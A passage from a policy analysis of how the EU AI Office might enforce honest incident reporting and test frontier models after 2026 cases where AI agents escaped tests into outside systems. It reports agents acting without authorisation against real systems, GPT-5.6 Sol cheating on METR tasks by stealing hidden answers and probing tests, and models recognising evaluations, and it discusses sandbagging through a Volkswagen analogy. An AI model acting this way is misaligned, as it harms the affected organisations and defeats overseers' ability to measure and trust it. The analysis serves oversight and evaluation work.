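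The Act's definition of a serious incident covers the kinds of harm for which the Code of Practice sets deadlines, except cybersecurity breaches. If an agent entered a company's systems and did little damage, the agent's developer could argue that only the voluntary Code required a report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that developers had to report the Hugging Face incident but may not have to report future ones.

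OpenAI's response to the wiki case relies on a similar uncertainty. The company treated the case as misalignment, meaning that its models had behaved in ways it did not intend, and not as a security incident like the one at Hugging Face. It said that the AI community does "not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment", according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026), and promised to publish a framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* agrees that the case does not fit neatly into the Code's categories of security breaches and serious harm. OpenAI's point about the wiki is reasonable, but its framework could not change what the Act requires.

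When Virkkunen met journalists in Lisbon on 9 November, she was asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents. She said that they had, but that the Office lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Her answer is consistent with the missing RubyGems report if she meant that both companies had filed reports, not that they had reported every incident.

She said the gaps also arise because companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If she is right, even honest incident reports could leave the Office with a very incomplete count.

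### Which letter asked what

Press accounts disagree about when the Commission asked the companies about these incidents. The disagreement began in October, when Virkkunen first named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of formal requests in an interview covered by dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies.

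In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) cites a Euronews report, which Constantin had not verified, that the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily but the Office judged these insufficient and sent its requests. In a speech in Dublin that day, Virkkunen listed the same subjects as the August safety requests, so she was probably describing those requests and not a new letter.

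Bloomberg reported that the Office sent its questions about the incidents themselves in October, but Virkkunen said on 9 November that it had sent them "last Friday", 6 November. Her date is more reliable because she was speaking on the record three days later. The Office may also have contacted the companies informally in October, when the scientific panel was discussing the incidents. KultureGeek reported two requests to each company, which is consistent with one in August and one in November.

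| | August safety request | Questions of 6 November |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers of the most advanced models | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Subjects | Security, outside evaluation, and monitoring after release | The number of incidents, the models involved, effects in the EU, changes to risk assessment and safety practices, and whether new models are harder to monitor |
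| Replies | Received by 9 November | Reportedly received on 24 November |

KultureGeek, a small technology site, gives no source for the date of 24 November. The date is plausible, since the Commission said on 4 December that it was assessing both companies' replies. If it is correct, the companies answered within 18 days.

As of 4 December, the Commission had confirmed only the requests for information and the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that it planned to open proceedings as early as that month, but might wait until January. Headlines in October about an "investigation" referred to the requests for information. Opening proceedings would begin a formal case, but would not establish that either company had done anything wrong.

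Neither company immediately replied to Bloomberg's request for comment. In its undated statement *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, OpenAI says it will keep strengthening its approach to complying with the Act and argues that the rules should be flexible and proportionate.

### Whether the Act covers models still under test

The Commission's case may depend on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a company places the model on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

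According to Punto Informatico, some legal experts conclude that the Act covers only models already on the market. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to unreleased models. He described the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market", which do not fit a model that has never been on sale but has entered someone else's systems.

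Four members of the European Parliament also say that the Act does not cover research and testing, and want to close the gap. According to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026), one of them is Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act. Benifei told Soares that the Office can evaluate, restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market". The two statements are consistent because his concern is about models not yet on that market.

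The Commission disagrees, but its officials have described its position in different ways. It told Soares in September that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. A month later, an official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. Regnier likewise told AFP that the Act can apply from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

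The difference between these positions could decide a case about poor risk assessment. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a developer's duties begin with pre-training, the Commission can ask whether the developer should have foreseen the escape and built stronger barriers. But if the Act applies only once the model has escaped, the developer made its main mistake, the weak barriers, before it had any duties under the Act. The Commission might then have a case only about a late or missing incident report.

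The Act's wording gives the Commission some support for the wider position. Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may come from "development", and developers may have to notify the Commission of a model before they release it. These rules would have less purpose if the Act covered nothing before release. A company could reply that "development" refers to choices made in the laboratory that cause harm after release, and that a notification duty does not bring all the testing that follows it under the Act.

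The Act's text gives less support to the idea that a test falls within the Act if it affects the EU market. Such effects explain why the EU would want to intervene, but Article 2(8) does not mention them. The exception for real-world testing is not a perfect fit either. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, carried out to collect data, which does not describe an agent accidentally entering a stranger's server.

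*EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, a paper on medical AI, offers the Commission a partial analogy. It explains how an activity can count as real-world testing and fall within the Act, and warns that developers could misuse the research exemption by adding live data to simulated environments. The Commission could argue that a hacking test connected to the internet was never confined to a laboratory. That argument would be more persuasive if the developer had knowingly connected the model than if it believed the connection was closed.

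The Article 2(8) exclusion matters less if the model was already on the market, because it covers only activity before that point. One of the models involved in Anthropic's incidents was Mythos 5, which a limited number of partners could use. If Anthropic supplied it to any of those partners in the EU in the course of business before the test, the company would have difficulty arguing that the model was not yet on the EU market. The Commission therefore needs to know which version ran in each test and when that version became available. Its November questions included which models had been involved.

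The Commission would also have to show an effect in the EU if it relied on the narrower position. Hugging Face is American, and Bloomberg reports that the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. The wiki has a clearer connection to Europe because it is German, but the harm there appears smaller, so that incident may be the hardest to call serious.

Even if the Act covers tests, a suitable remedy may be hard to find. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer could say it had fixed the problem or switched to another model. He suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, perhaps including limits on internet access until a developer had solved its safety problems. Such a limit would be more useful than a sales ban if the model was not yet for sale.

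### Incidents before the powers began

The incidents both companies disclosed in the summer happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. EU law generally does not allow a heavier penalty than the one in force at the time of the offence, so a company could argue that it cannot be fined for poor risk assessment in May or July.

The Commission could answer that Article 55 already prohibited the conduct and that the Act, published in 2024, had set out the fines. No court has decided this question. The Commission would have a stronger case against a breach that continued after 2 August, such as a developer's ongoing failure to report a serious incident. A false reply to one of the formal requests would avoid the problem, because all the requests date from after the powers began.

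This makes the companies' replies particularly important. A false reply would be harder to excuse under Article 2(8), since answering the Commission is not research or testing. A company could argue that a question about an excluded test went beyond what the Commission needed to assess compliance. That is an argument for refusing to answer or challenging the request in court, but it would not easily justify a false answer.

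### Concealment or poor risk assessment

To prove poor risk assessment, the Commission would have to show that a developer breached Article 55 by underestimating what its agents could do or failing to take adequate precautions. This could be true even if the developer had been completely open about its mistakes. A concealment case would depend on what the developer knew and had to disclose.

The public facts about Hugging Face and the three organisations that Claude entered point more to poor risk assessment than to concealment, because both companies told the Commission before the news became public. That conclusion could change if, for example, internal records showed that agents had left earlier tests and that staff had removed those cases from a Model Report. Nothing made public by 4 December shows this.

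The wiki and RubyGems cases raise more questions about reporting. In each, the Commission would need to establish four things:

1. The Act applied, although the agents may have been under test.
2. The incident was serious enough to require a report.
3. OpenAI knew, or could not have been unaware, that its models were involved.
4. OpenAI then failed to report without undue delay.

OpenAI could contest the first two points as questions of law. The other two depend on its internal records. OpenAI's contact with the Office about RubyGems would make deliberate secrecy harder to prove, but it would not replace a report the Act required. If the contact began only after press coverage of the incident, it would help OpenAI much less.

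The Commission's November questions may produce better evidence than either case. An incident report describes one event, but the Commission also asked how many incidents had happened. If an uncounted incident later turned up in a company's logs, the dispute would be about how carefully the company had searched.

Anthropic's review shows that a developer can search a very large number of tests, so a company that barely searched would struggle to argue that its search was reasonable. Anthropic may still have undercounted, because a review can find only incidents that left recognisable traces in the tests it covers. If the Commission doesn't know how each company searched, it could wrongly conclude that the company that searched most thoroughly has the worst record.

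### Pressure from the United States

Any proceedings would involve two of America's most important AI companies. President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg reports that the probes could increase tensions. According to AP, large EU fines on American companies had already annoyed him by the end of July.

Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned in August that the US government might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. He told Euronews (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026) that the US government had reacted this way to earlier action under the EU's digital rules, including an attempt to fine Google. This does not prove that politics has influenced the timing of the inquiries. Bloomberg does not explain why the decision might slip to January,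 and the Commission had received the latest replies less than two weeks before Bloomberg's report.

American opinion is also more divided than Trump's position suggests. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that several US states were investigating too. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss the subject with Congress.

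The EU's inquiries may also reveal facts that American law does not require companies to disclose. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover incidents like the one on the German wiki.

The US government could also make an inquiry harder. It severely restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos outside the country, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, needed months of negotiations before it could test the model, according to AFP. A European official told AFP that this could happen again. If the Commission used Article 92 to demand access to a restricted model, the developer might say that its own government had forbidden it to comply. The Commission could still open a case over the refusal, but showing that the company was at fault would be harder, and a fine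 would not give the Commission's evaluators access to the model.

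## Enforcing truthful reporting compared with grading capabilities

The AI Office could fine Tarn Labs for a false report and still not know how dangerous Tarn 4 is. To find out, someone has to test the model. In independent grading, a body that the developer does not control runs the tests and reports a result, such as "Tarn 4 completed 14 of 20 hacking exercises".

| | Enforcing truthful reporting | Grading capabilities |
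|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the developer disclose what it knew and had to disclose? | What can the model do? |
| Evidence | Reports, answers to requests, logs and staff messages | The model's performance in tests |
| Standard of proof | The Commission must prove an infringement and at least negligence | The grader gives an estimate and a margin of error |
| Output | A legal decision, which the developer can challenge in court | A score or an assessment of risk, which other testers can try to repeat |
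| Consequence | A fine, or an order to correct the documents | None by itself, although a regulator or customer may act on it |

Uncertainty has opposite effects on enforcing truthful reporting and grading capabilities. Officials should not fine Tarn if they think it 60% likely that the company lied, but Tarn should add safeguards before releasing Tarn 4 if a grader thinks it 60% likely that the model can disable a hospital's network.

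### Testers without legal powers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the science ministry. Its mission is to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI, according to a contract notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site. It evaluates the most advanced models but can neither compel a developer to hand one over nor fine a developer that refuses. METR, a non-profit organisation in California, has no public powers either.

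Even so, AISI has tested models that the Commission could not. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*, AISI had already examined Claude Mythos Preview when the Commission was still meeting with Anthropic about the model. Developers may be more willing to give access to a tester that cannot punish them.

AISI has also found problems that a reader of company documents might miss. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 AISI described 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

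Schwab and her co-authors studied 20 jurisdictions where no developer of the most advanced models has its headquarters, including the EU. Almost every evaluation body they found lacked the power to act on its results. Outside the EU, none had a binding law requiring developers to evaluate their models. The study is a working paper and leaves out the United States and China, but it suggests that the EU's combination of testing and legal powers is rare.

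### Why enforcement might not be enough

The case for independent grading can be set out in four steps:

1. The Office judges a model mainly from the developer's evidence.
2. An honest report can still be wrong.
3. Fines deter lying but not ignorance.
4. Enforcing honest reporting therefore cannot replace measuring the model.

### How far the Office depends on the developer's evidence

The Office did rely mainly on developers' evidence in 2026, and had apparently not yet evaluated a model itself.

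Although Article 92 is part of an enforcement law, it gives the AI Office the power to grade models' capabilities. The Office could use the results of an evaluation to judge the risk without ever accusing the developer of anything.

The outside evaluators that the Code of Practice normally requires are another source of evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), their access can include the model's activations and gradients, which are numbers from inside the model that help testers understand its behaviour. But the developer chooses the evaluators, and sometimes doesn't need any before release.

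Access may not be enough either. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers still decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Tarn might have to record, for example, that it stopped after 20 attempts and considered a 10% success rate acceptable. The Office could then compare Tarn's choices with those of other developers, although it would still need technical knowledge to judge whether the choices were sensible.

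### One model, three results

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three very different estimates of the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all from the same tests. METR gives models software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. It then estimates the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated when METR tested it. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests METR would use to mark its work. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. Its estimate of the model's capabilities depended on how it scored these attempts.

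| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Reasonable arguments support more than one way of grading a model that steals the answer to a programming task. The model has not shown that it can write the program, but someone worried about hacking may care a great deal that it found a way to steal the answer.

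METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 test tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so a few results can change the estimate considerably.

Suppose Tarn's Framework requires stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, and Tarn 4 gets the same results as GPT-5.6 Sol. Tarn could honestly report 11.3 hours, explain its scoring and conclude that the model is below the limit. Another honest tester could reach the opposite conclusion. The Office could fine Tarn for an incomplete answer if it had asked for every estimate and Tarn sent only the lowest, but it would still not know which estimate to use.

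This is some evidence that honest reports can be wrong, but stronger evidence that they can be uncertain. METR explained the problem and gave all three numbers. It also concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the most advanced existing models in software and research tasks, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores OpenAI had shared. So an independent grader relied partly on the developer's evidence when its own measurement was inconclusive.

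### Good scores on the wrong tests

A report can also be accurate but say little about the danger. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examines whether public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, cover the risks in the Code.

The researchers chose six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total. Five were in use at leading developers, and the sixth was a newer set written by experts. They checked which of 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies from the Code each question tested.

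The researchers used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify all the questions. To check that a model could do this, they first had human experts label a sample of 597 questions and compared three models with the experts. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

The benchmarks concentrated on a few familiar problems. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. One question could count towards several categories. Only 31 questions tested offensive hacking, 17 tested knowledge related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and five tested autonomy. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

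The researchers also grouped the questions under the Code's four main systemic risks. The Code does not specify which capabilities belong to which risk, so they used their own judgement.

| Systemic risk | Related questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% |
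| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

Even these numbers overstate how many questions test for the risks. Of the 844 questions on loss of control, 813 concerned misalignment with human values, and most of those tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. The high number for manipulation is also misleading, because the study counted ordinary factual questions as tests of whether a model makes things up.

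The study supports its conclusion that public benchmarks are not enough on their own. Even if Tarn accurately reported excellent scores on all six benchmarks, the Office would still know almost nothing about whether Tarn 4 could attack a hospital. But the study does not show that developers fail to test for serious dangers, because it left out specialised tests such as SecureBio, a biology test that OpenAI and Anthropic both used, and could not include developers' private tests. The AI classifier also made mistakes, which matter most in categories with only a few questions.

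### Fines for avoidable ignorance

The Commission can fine negligent developers as well as dishonest ones, so the claim that fines do not deter ignorance is too broad. A developer that used only general-knowledge quizzes to assess hacking risk could be negligent if better tests were available.

The Code helps define what a careful developer would do. According to the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The Future of Life Institute (2025) explains that signatories must also try hard to draw out a model's abilities, using methods that match what likely attackers could do. For example, if criminals could give Tarn 4 hacking tools and a week to work, Tarn should test it with similar tools and a similar amount of time.

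The threat of a fine can therefore push a developer to use the best available tests, but it cannot make those tests good enough. Even if Tarn had used METR's method as carefully as METR did, it could still have been unsure whether its model's time horizon was 11 hours or 270 hours, and the Commission would have no grounds to call it negligent for that uncertainty.

The Commission would also need technical evidence to prove negligence. Suppose Tarn reports that Tarn 4 completed two of 20 hacking exercises, and independent evaluators find that it can complete 14. That difference would give the Office a good reason to ask how Tarn ran its tests. Without the independent evaluation, the Office might never realise that Tarn's tests were poor.

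Enforcement can reduce avoidable ignorance, but the Office often needs independent measurements to show that the ignorance was avoidable. Better tests would help the Office more than higher fines for risks that nobody can measure well yet.

### Re-running a sample of results

Independent measurement can also help the Office catch false reports without repeating every test. Suppose Tarn reports 40 test results for its next model and four are false. The Office picks five of the 40 at random and has evaluators rerun those tests.

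The first result the Office chooses has a 36 in 40 chance of being true. If each result chosen is true, the chance for the next is 35 in 39, then 34 in 38, 33 in 37 and 32 in 36. Multiplying these gives a 57% chance that all five are true, so the Office has about a 43% chance of choosing at least one false result.

| Results re-run | Chance of including at least one of four false results |
|---|---|
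| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 17 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |

The Office could improve its chances by choosing more carefully which results to re-run. If 12 of the 40 results concern hacking and all four false ones are among them, a random sample of five from those 12 would include at least one false result about 93% of the time. A flag that pointed to the hacking tests could therefore save a lot of work.

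Even when a random check picks a false result, re-running the test may not prove it false. AI models do not give the same answer every time, so a small difference between the reported result and the re-run may be due to chance. If a re-run exposed a false result only half the time, the chance of catching Tarn with five random checks would fall from 43% to 23%.

Even 23% might be enough to deter Tarn. In the earlier example, where launching early was worth €90 million and being caught cost €500 million, concealment stopped being profitable once the chance of detection passed 18%. This assumes that Tarn expects the checks and that the Commission can use a mismatch to prove an infringement.

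Re-running tests can miss two important problems. The Office can only re-run tests whose results it receives, so it would not find the three that Tarn discarded. And if Tarn's testers gave the model too little time, evaluators who copied their method would get the same low score. To find out what the model can do, the evaluators would have to design some of their own tests.

The Office may also struggle to make such checks routine. Article 92 does not mention random checks, and each request for access must include reasons. For a model with systemic risk, the Office could give investigating that risk as its reason, but Tarn might reply that choosing tests at random is not a reason. A developer could avoid the dispute by agreeing to the checks.

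### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows how measurement and enforcement can work together. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment that measured their exhaust, and they published the results in 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times as much as allowed. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

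The Volkswagens passed the official laboratory tests because their software detected the test conditions and switched on the full emission controls, then reduced those controls on the road. Volkswagen hid this from the regulators for years, despite the risk of large penalties.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, the non-profit group that commissioned the researchers, had hoped to show that diesel cars sold in America were clean. The results showed that something was wrong, but not why.

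Regulators with legal powers established why Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted too much. The company first offered technical explanations and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. The American authorities then made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests.

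Tarn could deceive the Office similarly by making Tarn 4 perform worse whenever it recognised an official test. An unannounced test under realistic conditions might expose this, as the road tests did with Volkswagen. But a model may also learn to recognise tests without its developer intending it. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation it was in. A developer could then report misleading results in good faith, unlike Volkswagen, whose engineers knew what their software did.

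Cars are also easier than AI models to test independently. Anyone can rent a car, and scientists agree on how to measure nitrogen oxides. Independent researchers can use the public version of Tarn 4, but they need Tarn's help to test the model without its safeguards, and they have no agreed unit for measuring how dangerous it is.

### The case for public testing capacity

The civil society groups behind the November 2026 open letter want the EU to be able to verify what developers claim. They addressed the letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of state or government. According to Uuk, they argue that the danger grew sharply in 2026 because models gained strong hacking abilities and AI agents attacked European computer systems. The groups also support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada had proposed, and argue that these measures would help European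 companies.

Public testers do not need to win contracts from developers, and they can apply the same test to every model. They could also check claims that are not about test scores. To verify Tarn's figure for training computation, for example, the Office could request the developer's invoices for computing power and compare them with the number of chips Tarn declared.

The EU's legal powers make public testing even more useful. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation, so it cannot use that power without testers. A British or American public tester may find the same danger but has to persuade the developer to act.

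Several governments support independent evaluation of AI models. Finland and Estonia told other EU countries in a letter that Europe needs an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Hungary wants a team of independent evaluators who have already passed security checks. It also proposes placing outside evaluators in the developers' laboratories, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

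Public testing is expensive and exposed to political pressure. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the annual budget of the American government's testing centre at $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies about $80 million a year for the UK. The American centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. A public tester in Brussels could face political pressure too, particularly if its results threatened a trade agreement with the United States.

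### The case for cooperation

Supporters of cooperation can point out that a developer usually discovers a problem first. Its engineers may call the Office the same day if they trust it. But if they expect every conversation to become evidence, they will leave the response to their lawyers, and the Office may wait weeks for an answer that is accurate but not very helpful.

Some evidence supports this view. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's main hacking incidents before the public knew. OpenAI also chose to tell METR about incidents inside the company, which METR treated as a reassuring sign about OpenAI's safety practices. METR supports experimenting with outside evaluations before adding the "friction" of formal oversight.

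Matthieu Delescluse, the head of the Office's safety unit, described a similar approach early in 2026. He said that the unit was already talking to most developers of the most advanced models and could send formal requests if necessary, according to tportal. He also said that the Commission had ways to make companies use state-of-the-art evaluation methods. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) describes the EU's broader position that the Act is strong enough because companies must assess and reduce risks or face large fines and even bans. On this view, most companies will cooperate to avoid these penalties.

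Cooperation works best with developers that are already fairly honest, and it does little to help the Office identify the others. A company could hold friendly meetings with the Office every month and leave out the same tests each time. Cooperation also cannot correct a mistake that the developer and the Office share, such as believing that a weak test is adequate.

### The case for compulsory auditors

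A third approach would require developers to hire independent auditors, as large companies must for their accounts. The number of auditors could grow with the number of models, and the Commission would not have to recruit them all itself. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, give an economic argument for audits. In their mathematical model, an AI company decides how easy it will be to audit and how much effort to put into reducing harm. It does best by being just open enough to satisfy its customers' purchasing rules, because more openness costs money and makes penalties more likely. Its effort on safety follows a simple formula:

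effort = (penalty ÷ cost of effort) × (exposure through its own records and customers' checks + exposure through independent audits)

In the paper's worked example, an effort of 0.60 would remove the risk of harm completely. When customers find it hard to switch to another company and there are no independent audits, the company's effort is only 0.23, and the probability of harm is 37%. Easier switching raises the effort to 0.33 and reduces the probability to 27%. Adding strong audit rights raises the effort to 0.60. The formula implies that audits of that strength would be enough even if customers still found it hard to switch.

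The numbers are invented, so they cannot be used to predict what an EU audit rule would achieve. The model also assumes that more effort reliably reduces harm. It helps explain why a company might neglect a danger it could reduce, but it offers no guidance on dangers that nobody knows how to measure.

The industry's main objection is that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards leads to inconsistent methods (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). The Forum's members are leading AI developers with an interest in avoiding compulsory audits, but METR's three estimates support the point about standards. If the law required auditors to measure a model's time horizon without specifying how to treat cheating, two auditors could report very different results for the same model.

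Auditors also have a reason to please whoever pays them. If Tarn can choose its auditor, it may prefer one that asks few questions. The law could reduce this problem by letting the AI Office assign the auditor and charge Tarn for the audit. That would probably require new legislation, because the Act does not give the Office this power.

### Graders depend on developers too

Sceptics can fairly object that independent graders need developers' permission to do their work. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as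 robust formal oversight.

Closer access can increase this dependence. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace in its offices, where they can use its internal tools. Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The six can probably learn much more than they could from outside, but readers cannot know whether any removed findings matter.

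Relying on developers for funding raises a similar problem. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in computing credits, and Stan reports that OpenAI paid for them. Few non-profit organisations could afford such an investigation without the developer's help, though OpenAI's payment does not show that METR softened its findings.

Critics also question the graders' own views. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have attacked evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on AI risks. The best answer is to publish methods that others can repeat, so that sceptics can check the results without trusting the tester.

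The AI Office draws on the same small group of experts. 24 Chasa's *Страхове от AI разтърсиха Силициевата долина, Европа обаче остава спокойна* reports that the Office has hired independent researchers, including some from METR, to help with supervision. This gives the Office experienced testers, but a developer disputing their findings could point to their earlier work for that developer or a rival.

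The objection is a good reason to change how graders get access, but not to rely on developers' reports alone. Article 92 already lets evaluators appointed by the Commission test a model without signing the developer's confidentiality agreement or accepting its money. The Commission would then draw its own conclusions. It would still need the developer's engineers to explain how the model works, and it would have to check their explanations.
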